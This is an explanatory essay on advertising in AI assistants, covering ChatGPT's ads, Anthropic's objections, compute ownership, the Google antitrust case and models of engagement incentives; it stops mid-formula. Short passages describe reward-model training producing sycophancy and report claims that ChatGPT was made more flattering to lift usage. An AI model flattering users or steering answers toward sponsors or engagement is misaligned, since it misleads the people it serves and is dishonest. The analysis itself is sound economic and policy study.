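# Advertising, concentrated computing power and the design of AI assistants

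## The concern about ad-funded assistants, and who shows ads now

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system that answers questions and carries out tasks. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write software, look up facts, plan purchases and talk about their troubles. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and in February 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising inside ChatGPT to cover part of the cost. Google and Meta already earned most of their revenue from advertising. Critics fear that advertising revenue will lead assistants to favour sponsors, hold people's attention and encourage dependence. Dependence here means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that weakens their own ability or judgement. Defenders reply that ads keep a costly and useful service open to people who would not or could not pay for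 it.

### How assistants work and what they cost

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. The model produces an answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and for every piece the chips run a calculation over a large part of those numbers. Sending a web page to one more reader costs almost nothing, but an assistant's answer needs fresh computation each time, and longer answers need more of it. The industry calls the specialised chips, and the processing they do, "compute". *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025, at an estimated cost of more than $9 billion. That figure covers all the company's computing, so it doesn't give a cost per answer, but it explains why having a very large number of free users is a financial problem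 as well as a success.

Developers build the model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it fluency and a great deal of information but does not teach it to respond like an assistant. Then they train it on feedback. Usually, the model produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these judgements to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Other AI models can replace the human raters, and ordinary users can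 supply judgements by pressing a thumbs-up button.

The score in this procedure does not have to measure accuracy or benefit. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, training will produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A developer could also score answers by whether the user came back the next day or bought something, and the same method would train the assistant to encourage return visits or purchases.

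### How advertisers pay

Online advertisers pay per thousand times an ad appears, per click, or per result, such as a sale or sign-up. Multiplying the price of a click by the share of ads clicked (the click rate), then by 1,000, gives the revenue per thousand ads shown. The Keyword (2026), a small trade site, put the click rate on ChatGPT's ads in the spring of 2026 at 0.91%, against 6.4% for Google search. If both companies charged a hypothetical $2 a click, a thousand ads would bring OpenAI about $18 and Google $128. Most campaigns on ChatGPT now bid per click or per result, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so the company's ad income depends heavily on whether users act on the ads.

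Advertisers can pay for separate ads or for steering. A separate ad is labelled, appears beside or below an answer, and should not change the answer. Steering changes the answer itself to favour a paying party, through what the assistant selects, ranks, frames or leaves out. OpenAI sells separate ads and promises "answer independence", its name for the principle that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

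### The people who raised the concern

The worry about ad funding is older than AI assistants. In a 1998 academic paper on their prototype of Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, warned against funding search engines with ads. They expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which the prototype gave a high place to a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The result was useful, but a company selling phone ads would have trouble defending it to its advertisers. Brin and Page added that even experts find it hard to judge the quality of a search engine, so this kind of bias could go unnoticed for a long time.

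Google then became one of the world's largest sellers of advertising. It sold $72.5 billion of ads in the last quarter of 2024, about three-quarters of its parent company's revenue. Proserpio and Wilbur, two marketing scholars who quote the 1998 passage on the blog Platform Papers, also describe other reversals. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called advertising the price of an unremarkable product in 2009 and had changed his mind by 2019. Reed Hastings ruled out ads at Netflix in 2015, and Netflix introduced them in 2022. Proserpio and Wilbur conclude that successful platforms tend to end up selling ads, because a crowded platform makes prominence scarce and therefore valuable. These reversals are good evidence that a company's early refusal of advertising may not last, but weaker evidence that the change hurts users. The same two scholars point to research in which people used a search engine less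 when it showed fewer ads, apparently because ads can help people who are looking for a product.

Anthropic applied the argument to assistants in February 2026 in *Claude is a space to think*, a post explaining why it would keep its own assistant free of ads. Its example is a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes, such as stress, surroundings and habits. A company that sells ads also gains if the conversation ends in a purchase. Helping the user and making a sale will often be compatible, since some people who sleep badly need a new mattress. When they conflict and the ads influence the answer, the user may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is commercially motivated, whereas a page of search results at least shows alternatives.

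Anthropic objects to separate ads too. It argues that showing them gives a company a motive to increase engagement, measured by things like time spent and how often people return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It also argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, and that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it. It grants that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems.

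All of this is reasoning about incentives, and Anthropic offers no measurements of an ad-funded assistant. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its revenue comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost a company with a vast free audience. In the same month, it ran Super Bowl commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In the post, Anthropic leaves room to change its policy and promises to explain its reasons if it does. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make it wrong, but its point about engagement is weaker because a subscription company also profits when people keep coming back, since customers who stop using a service tend to stop paying for it.

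Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, the week the company's ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. She accepts that advertising can pay for access and does not think it immoral. She did not expect the first ads to break OpenAI's rules, but she feared that later versions would, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

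She cites Facebook as a precedent. It promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving people more control did the opposite. ChatGPT worries her more because people have told it about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, believing it had no ulterior agenda. She thinks nobody yet has the tools to understand how advertising based on that record might manipulate them.

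Hitzig's case is a forecast that rests mainly on one company's history. Her evidence that OpenAI had already begun to slip is less direct. She cites reports that it was optimising ChatGPT for daily active users, and infers that it probably did so by making the model more flattering. If she is right, usage targets can distort an assistant's design, and a company can adopt them without advertisers, since OpenAI had not yet sold any ads. Her remedies, which include subsidies from business customers and binding outside oversight, therefore target the incentives and do not require a ban on ads.

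### Who shows ads as of December 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once held a view close to the critics'. At Harvard in May 2024 he called advertising a "last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) traces how OpenAI moved away from that position. In December 2024 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI had no active plans for ads but was open to new sources of revenue. By April 2025 leaked internal forecasts showed "free user monetization" bringing in $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2029. The next month OpenAI recruited Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, to run its applications. In July Altman said he was "not totally against" ads. OpenAI used up $2.5 billion of cash in the first half of that year, which probably influenced the change more than any argument did.

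The test that began in February 2026 covered US users of the free and cheapest paid plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that subscribers to the more expensive plans saw no ads. The ads appear below the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how software infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers.

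Growth since then has been fast. Most published figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year and differ from actual annual revenue. The pilot reached a run rate of $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads directly through a self-service tool, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) presents as an opening to smaller firms. Ads reached the UK the same month and 31 more European markets over the summer, according to The Media Leader's *‘Impressive’ growth, but will it hit lofty targets?* On 31 August OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion, ads in over 40 countries and more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. During the autumn its ads business passed 80 countries and 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*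 reported. OpenAI was also hiring from Meta and cutting its prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

Friar gave the latest figures at an industry event in early December, saying that ads had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), from the small financial news site EconoTimes, reports her remarks and rightly cautions that one of the busiest shopping days of the year may have inflated the $3 billion figure. OpenAI's total run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ads were therefore about 4% of OpenAI's annualised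 revenue just before the holiday peak and about 6% at the peak. These percentages are approximate because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the total.

The share is even smaller over the whole calendar year. If the run rate rose in a straight line between the published points, and December keeps up the Cyber Monday pace, ads will have brought in a little under $1 billion in 2026. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's projected revenue for the year at $35 billion, so ads would make up between 2% and 3% of it. They would also fall well short of the $2.5 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI told investors to expect, according to Axios. Google sells more than $80 billion of ads every quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

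Advertising does not yet pay for much of OpenAI, but the company plans for ad revenue to grow. Axios reports projections of $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, assuming 2.75 billion weekly users that year. The 2030 figure is about $36 a year for each weekly user, compared with roughly $1 at the August run rate. Hitzig's prediction is about what a company does while trying to close a gap that large.

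Other companies have gone about it differently:

- **Google** has shown ads with the AI-written summaries in its search results since 2024, and in 2025 began testing them in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. At the end of 2025 it was still keeping them out of the separate Gemini app.
- **Microsoft** has carried ads in its assistant since 2023, when Copilot was still called Bing Chat.
- **Meta** began in December 2025 to use people's conversations with Meta AI, in most countries, to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. An assistant can thus earn advertising money without displaying an ad.
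- **Amazon** has put sponsored material in Rufus, its shopping assistant.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's company, owns the social network X, which sells ads. In August 2025 Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok. Depending on the labelling, that could come much closer to steering than ads below an answer do.
- **Anthropic** shows no ads in Claude. Business customers are its great strength, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as dominating that market.

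### The concern as five premises

Brin and Page, Anthropic and Hitzig emphasise different dangers. Put together as one argument, the concern needs five claims:

1. Companies that earn money from advertising hold much of the compute needed to train and run assistants.
2. Advertising revenue rewards a company for some things that its users would not choose, such as longer sessions than they want or recommendations that suit a sponsor.
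3. Those rewards reach the design of the assistant, whether through its training, the measures its developers watch or the content of its answers.
4. The resulting design changes people's attention, dependence or beliefs enough to matter.
5. Company promises, competition from rivals and the law do not prevent this.

The claim about compute concerns scale. If it were false, ad-funded assistants could still harm their users, but users could more easily go elsewhere. The other four claims form a chain, so the harm does not follow if any of them is false. For instance, OpenAI promises answer independence, which amounts to denying that ad revenue influences the content of the answers. Anthropic replies that the revenue can influence the assistant's design through engagement, even when it influences none of the answers.

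Someone could also accept all five claims and still favour advertising because they think free access for a billion people is worth some distortion. If subscriptions or investors who want growth reward the same behaviour, an assistant could be tuned to hold attention even without advertisers, and removing ads would not fix that.

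## Who owns the computing power, and how much of it advertising pays for

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies combined held about 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

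Most of these companies sell some advertising, but that isn't enough to establish the first premise, because a company can sell advertising without depending on it or own chips without running an assistant on them.

### How Epoch counts the chips

No company publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch estimates how many each manufacturer has sold, mostly from the manufacturer's revenue and average prices. It then converts the chips to a common unit, the "H100-equivalent", based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

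Working out who bought the chips is harder. Google and Amazon design some of their own, and Epoch AI credits those to the designer. Most of the rest come from Nvidia, which has said that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending (what it pays for buildings and equipment). For example, analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have been getting a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised its 2025 figure to about 13%. It runs the whole calculation many times, drawing each input from a plausible range, and reports the middle result.

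The ranges are wide, and Google's fleet could be from 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so revisions can move the total by several points. H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical top speed, which can differ from its performance on real work, and the count includes chips that buyers had not yet switched on. Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison because the data were not final. Its September 2026 figures on who uses the compute also stop at December 2025, and the companies have spent heavily since then.

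### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, which let out computing capacity to other firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and answering users, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
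|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Google's and Meta's laboratories account for 42% of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold no advertising in 2025, account for 48%. All five laboratories together probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, image and video models, and other uses.

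Google and Meta also use much of their compute for things other than assistants. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mainly through businesses paying to use Gemini, and 57% of the other half. Together, that is 46% of Google's machine-learning compute (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%), with a range of 32% to 67%.

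Meta has no cloud division. Besides its AI laboratory, the main use of its compute is recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads each person sees on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch estimates that the laboratory gets about 52% of Meta's compute, with a range of 33% to 81%, and acknowledges that this involves a lot of guesswork. A large part of the compute that these two companies own therefore serves feeds, advertising and paying cloud customers.

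Renting also loosens the connection between owning chips and designing an assistant. Google collects the same rent from Anthropic whether or not Claude recommends products. But a cloud company still has power over supply. Much cloud capacity is already committed under long-term contracts, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Someone hoping to launch a large ad-free assistant would probably have to rent from companies that have their own assistants.

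### Estimating advertising's share

Multiplying each owner's share of the world's AI compute by advertising's share of its revenue gives a rough estimate of how much of that compute advertising pays for. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $82.3 billion, or 72%, of its $113.8 billion revenue from advertising in the last quarter of 2025, according to James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, a copy of the company's release. Meta earned $63.06 billion, or 98%, of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

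Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle earn most of their money from retail, software and cloud services. The table uses assumed, round figures for advertising's share of their revenue: 10% at Amazon, 5% at Microsoft and zero at Oracle.

| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Advertising's share of revenue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 72% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 5% (assumed) | 1% |
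| Amazon | 13% | 10% (assumed) | 1% |
| Meta | 11% | 98% | 11% |
| Oracle | 5% | 0% (assumed) | 0% |
| **Total** | **71%** | | **31%** |

Of the five big owners, only Google and Meta depend heavily on advertising. They account for 29 of the 31 percentage points. Doubling the assumed advertising shares of Amazon and Microsoft would raise the total only to about 33%, and Google and Meta would still account for almost nine-tenths of it.

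The 31% figure doesn't show that advertising pays for that share of the world's AI compute, because companies pool their revenue and nobody can say which dollars bought chips and which paid salaries. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a company has left to invest. In the last quarter of 2025, the division that contains Google's advertising made an operating profit of $40.1 billion, more than Alphabet's total of $35.9 billion, because other parts of the company lost money. Measured by profit, advertising probably mattered more to Google's spending than its 72% share of revenue suggests.

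Google Cloud has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $30.7 billion in revenue, twice as much as a year earlier, and made $11.1 billion in operating profit, more than a quarter of Alphabet's total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If subscriptions and devices earned about as much as at the end of 2025, advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue had fallen to about 65%. Using that share in the table lowers the total from 31% to 29%.

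Investors also pay for chips. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). It spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the same quarter, had free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, and announced a new class of stock to help fund its AI work, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

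A company that raises money this way still depends on advertising if advertising will eventually repay the investors. Meta has little else to repay them with yet. Alphabet has an alternative, since it holds contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). It has also committed to $924.4 billion of purchases.

At OpenAI, advertising pays for almost none of the compute so far. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its ad revenue for the year would cover about 2% of that. The bill is larger than OpenAI's projected revenue from all sources, so investors and lenders must be covering part of it. (Epoch uses a reported $16.3 billion for OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, well above DeepLearning.AI's estimate of more than $9 billion.)

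### What changes when users have nowhere to go

Concentration matters because the main penalty for making a product worse is losing users. Suppose a change raises ad revenue per user by a fraction *g* but drives away a fraction *l* of users. Total revenue is then (1 + *g*)(1 − *l*) times what it was, so the change increases total revenue whenever *g* is greater than *l* / (1 − *l*). For example, a change that brings in 5% more per user increases total revenue as long as fewer than about 4.8% of users leave. If users have no alternative, *l* is close to zero, and almost any gain per user increases total revenue, however much users dislike the change.

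Losing free users hurts a company less with an assistant than with a search engine, because each free user of an assistant costs a noticeable amount to serve and the company saves that money when they leave. Competition is only a partial remedy, since in some economic models more of it makes design worse, but people who can leave at least have some recourse.

The best evidence that a dominant ad-funded company can escape this penalty comes from the US government's case against Google. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had used exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to illegally monopolise the markets for general search and for the text ads that accompany it (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024). The contracts made Google the default search engine. By 2020 Google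 handled nearly 90% of US searches, and almost 95% of those on mobile devices (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%.

The evidence that Google had monopoly power included one of its own studies, which found that it could reduce the quality of its search results without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Google also admitted that it changed the product without worrying that users might go elsewhere. The study does not prove that Google made its results worse, and the court's opinion called its search engine the best in the industry.

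The court did find that Google had treated advertisers worse. The U.S. Department of Justice's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the court's conclusion that Google charged more for text ads than a competitive market would have allowed. Google also gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches related to the words the advertiser chose. Being unable to leave Google thus hurt advertisers, who were paying customers and have far more reason than ordinary users to notice a decline.

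By the time the court considered remedies, assistants had become possible rivals to search engines. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) found that Google had paid billions for exclusive access to the most efficient ways of reaching users. He wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from extending to AI, so he banned exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Google Search and Chrome. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for prominent placement. The final judgment later limited default-placement contracts to one year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

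These remedies should make it easier for another company's assistant to appear on a new phone, but they don't change who owns the chips. A rival whose assistant appears on a million phones still has to find the computing power to serve the people who own them.

No company yet dominates AI assistants the way Google dominates search. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua, which puts it in the same range as ChatGPT. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's ads can open Gemini in seconds. Leaving could become harder, though, because an assistant that can draw on years of a user's conversations is more useful than one that has none. A person could also change assistants several times and still be using one from a company with a reason to add ads, since most of the free alternatives come from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell advertising.

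### Subscriptions, open models and cheaper training

Anthropic's growth is the clearest evidence that an assistant company can pay for a great deal of compute without advertising. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Advertising still brings in only a few per cent of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used nearly half of the five developers' compute, therefore get most of their money from subscriptions, business customers and investors.

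OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power has also been rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If the two companies together had a 20% share and kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would double that share in about two and a half years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and that pace may be impossible to sustain. Even if it continued, the same few cloud companies would still own most of the chips. The growth would also count against the premise only if OpenAI remained mostly free of advertising, and OpenAI plans the opposite.

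Open-weight models are another way to provide assistants without ads. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it, change it and offer it to others. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For most everyday questions, a four-month lag matters little. Open-weight models make it hard for any company to monopolize good assistants, and a university or public broadcaster could run one of these models for its own users.

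Training is also getting cheaper. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so the cost of a fixed amount of training falls by nearly a quarter annually and by more than half over three years. Improved methods that need less computation reduce it further. The leading developers have used these savings to train larger models, and their bills have gone up. A newcomer willing to stay a little behind them can spend less instead.

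Neither development removes the cost of answering people, and the *Epoch Brief* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A small organisation can now get a good model for free, but offering it free to hundreds of millions of people would take more chips than most companies outside the big five own, and a way to pay for them.

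## What advertising revenue rewards a company for doing

Critics fear that advertising rewards companies for making conversations longer than users need. Whether a company gains from a longer conversation depends on how it charges and how much each answer costs to produce.

### The value of one more message

Suppose a person sends *m* messages a month and each costs the company *c* to answer. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly price *p* yields a monthly profit of *p* − *cm*, so each extra message lowers profit by *c*. If ads bring in *a* per message, a free user yields a monthly profit of (*a* − *c*)*m*, so each extra message raises profit whenever *a* is greater than *c*.

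Suppose an answer costs the company 0.4 cents, a subscription costs the user $20 a month, and free users see one ad for every three messages. If a thousand ads earn $18, as in the earlier example of a $2 click, ads bring in 0.6 cents per message.

| Monthly profit (illustrative) | 300 messages | 400 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $18.80 | $18.40 |
| Free user who sees ads | $0.60 | $0.80 |

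The subscriber is worth far more, but only the free user becomes more profitable by sending more messages. If an answer cost 0.8 cents, the company would lose 0.2 cents on each of the free user's messages and would want fewer of them. Social feeds rarely have this problem, because showing one more post costs almost nothing. For an assistant, whether an extra message makes or loses money can change over time. Cheaper computing lowers *c*, and OpenAI's plan to earn far more from ads per user would probably raise *a*.

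An average also hides differences between messages. A company probably earns less from advertisers on the fortieth message about an essay than on the first message about a holiday, so it could gain from prolonging some conversations and lose from prolonging others.

Usage caps limit the effect, since a person who has reached the cap can't send another message. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that when OpenAI launched its ads, free users could switch them off by accepting fewer daily messages. The formula explains the offer, because without ads *a* is zero and every free message is a cost. But the company sets the cap, and can raise it if ads start to pay for more messages.

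Renewals give subscription companies a reason to encourage heavier use, as advertising does. If a subscriber renews each month with probability *r*, they stay for 1/(1 − *r*) months on average and bring in a total of (*p* − *cm*)/(1 − *r*). At 300 messages a month and a 90% renewal rate, that is $188. An increase to 400 messages costs the company another 40 cents a month, but the total still rises if the renewal rate goes above about 90.2%. A subscription company therefore gains from heavier use that makes people even slightly less likely to cancel. It loses money on heavier use that doesn't affect renewal, whereas an ad-funded company may profit from that too.

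Free users may also subscribe later. If one more free message raises the chance of a $188 subscription by 1 in 40,000, that message is worth 0.47 cents, more than the 0.4 cents it costs to answer. A company could therefore want free users to send more messages even if it showed no ads. Advertising strengthens that incentive and extends it to people who will never pay.

### Intent and attention

Intent advertising and attention advertising can reward opposite kinds of conversation. Intent advertising reaches people who are looking for something now, as in search, while attention advertising reaches people occupied with something else, as in a social feed. In attention advertising, the company charges for each ad it shows.

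Suppose a conversation about which mattress to buy lasts three messages and one about the plot of a novel lasts 60. As before, each answer costs 0.4 cents and there is one ad for every three messages. An attention advertiser pays 1.8 cents for each ad shown. An intent advertiser pays $3 a click, and people click 5% of the ads in the mattress conversation but only 0.05% of those in the novel conversation. All these numbers are illustrative.

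| Profit per conversation | Attention advertising | Intent advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress, 3 messages | 0.6 cents | 13.8 cents |
| Novel, 60 messages | 12 cents | −21 cents |

A company that sells advertisers its users' attention does best when a user, such as a novelist working on a draft, keeps typing, whereas one that sells access to people who are ready to buy does best when someone shopping for a mattress clicks an ad. After that click, the second company has little reason to prolong the conversation.

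The history of the two largest ad sellers fits this difference. *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets* (Choi and Jeon, 2022) cites figures from the UK's competition regulator showing that Facebook showed users 40–50 ads per hour in 2016 and 50–60 in 2019, so each extra hour a person spent there became more valuable. In 2016, Google removed the ads to the right of its search results and raised the maximum number above them from three to four. Several advertisers told the regulator that Google's changes to the number and presentation of ads had made people more likely to click on ads than on ordinary results. Intent advertising can therefore distort a product without making anyone stay longer.

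ChatGPT's ads are closer to intent advertising, since OpenAI matches them to the conversation and most campaigns bid per click or per result. But people also use ChatGPT to write code or talk about their troubles, and an ad shown then reaches someone occupied with something else. This may partly explain why people click on ads in ChatGPT much less often than on Google's, though the ads' position below the answer could also matter.

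A company that charges per click still gains from more use, because every ad shown is another chance of a click, but it probably gains more from frequent visits than from long ones. A company selling intent advertising wants people to open its assistant whenever they might buy something, so it benefits from a daily habit even if each visit is short. OpenAI's ad pricing therefore supports Anthropic's worry about return visits better than its worry about time spent.

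Advertising revenue also gives OpenAI a reason to make answers better, at least when people are shopping. Ji and colleagues assume that a more capable assistant understands a person's needs better, which makes it easier to choose an ad the person will click. They acknowledge that reports from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about their ads motivate this assumption but do not prove it.

Meta instead uses conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, so it gains information about the person from a conversation. A longer conversation may reveal more, but it could also cost Meta money if the person would otherwise have spent the time scrolling past ads.

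### Competing for limited time

The formula for one more message does not account for competing companies. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that offer free services, earn money from the time people spend on them, and can make a service worse to get more of that time. Each company chooses a level of "addictiveness", *d*. A person sees these levels, decides which services to join, and then divides limited time among them.

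Raising *d* has two effects. It lowers the benefit a person gets from the service as a whole, and it raises the benefit of spending a little more time there. In one of their examples, the benefit from *t* units of time is

*u* = 1 − e^−(*t* − *d*)

With one unit of time, raising *d* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the total benefit from 0.63 to 0.55 but raises the benefit of additional time from 0.37 to 0.45 per unit. Similarly, a game that wipes out a player's streak after one missed day is worse overall but harder to skip on any given day. Ichihashi and Kim explain the pattern partly through habit, since past use raises the amount a person needs to get the same satisfaction. In their account, a person also decides sensibly whether to join but is more short-sighted when later deciding how long to stay.

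If only one company exists and people would spend all their available time on its service even if it were not addictive, the company gains nothing from a higher *d*, so it chooses zero. If a rival enters, people still have the same amount of time, but each company can take some of the other's share by making its own service slightly more addictive. Both keep doing so until people are about to drop one of the services.

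The table applies the example function to a person with one unit of time and no other use for it. "Paid" means the company charges a fixed price to join and earns nothing from time spent.

| Services available | Addictiveness | User's benefit, minus any price |
|---|---|---|
| One free service | 0 | 0.63 |
| Two free services | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Two paid services | 0 | 0.48 |
| One paid service | 0 | 0 |

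This person is worse off with two competing free services than with a monopoly. Companies that charge don't make their services addictive. They earn the same however long people stay, so they do best by offering a good service and raising the price. But in this example, the price is more than the improvement is worth. People who can leave one addictive service and spend the time on another get a better deal than they would from two companies that charge. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this holds whenever people have a fixed amount of time to divide among at least two services.

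The comparison between monopoly and competition reverses when people have plenty of time. A single company can then gain more use by raising *d*, and it keeps raising it until its service is barely worth using. If there is a rival, people can switch, so competition leaves them better off or at least no worse off. This case may be closer to the present market for assistants, since many people could still spend much more time using one.

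In the model, a limit on the total time people spend can stop a monopolist from making its service addictive, but two rivals would still have a motive to do so because they compete for shares of the permitted time. A suitable limit on each service would remove that motive. The daily message caps on free assistants resemble limits of the second kind, although companies choose them to control costs.

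Several of the model's assumptions fit AI assistants badly. In the basic version, users' time brings in revenue and costs nothing to serve, so the company has a stronger motive to increase use than it would if an assistant's answers cost more than its ads earned. The model also assumes that prices do not depend on use, which leaves out the effect of use on whether subscribers renew. A real subscription company can gain from habit, as the $188 example showed, so charging users would not necessarily reduce addictiveness to zero.

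People in the model also know how addictive a service is before they join. But a company can change an assistant after someone has used it for a year, and the user may not notice, so the reward for making it more addictive could be larger than the model implies. Some changes, however, make a service both better and more absorbing. Ichihashi and Kim found that competition improved quality when they analysed features of that kind.

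### When the price is stuck at zero

Choi and Jeon studied a different choice, in which a company can change its product in a way that helps advertisers and harms users, or the reverse. Let *u* be the benefit each user gets, *p* the price and *D*(*u* − *p*) the number of people who join, which rises with what is left after paying. Each user is worth *β* to advertisers and the company together, and the company keeps a share *τ* of that. Its profit is

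*D*(*u* − *p*) × (*p* + *τβ*)

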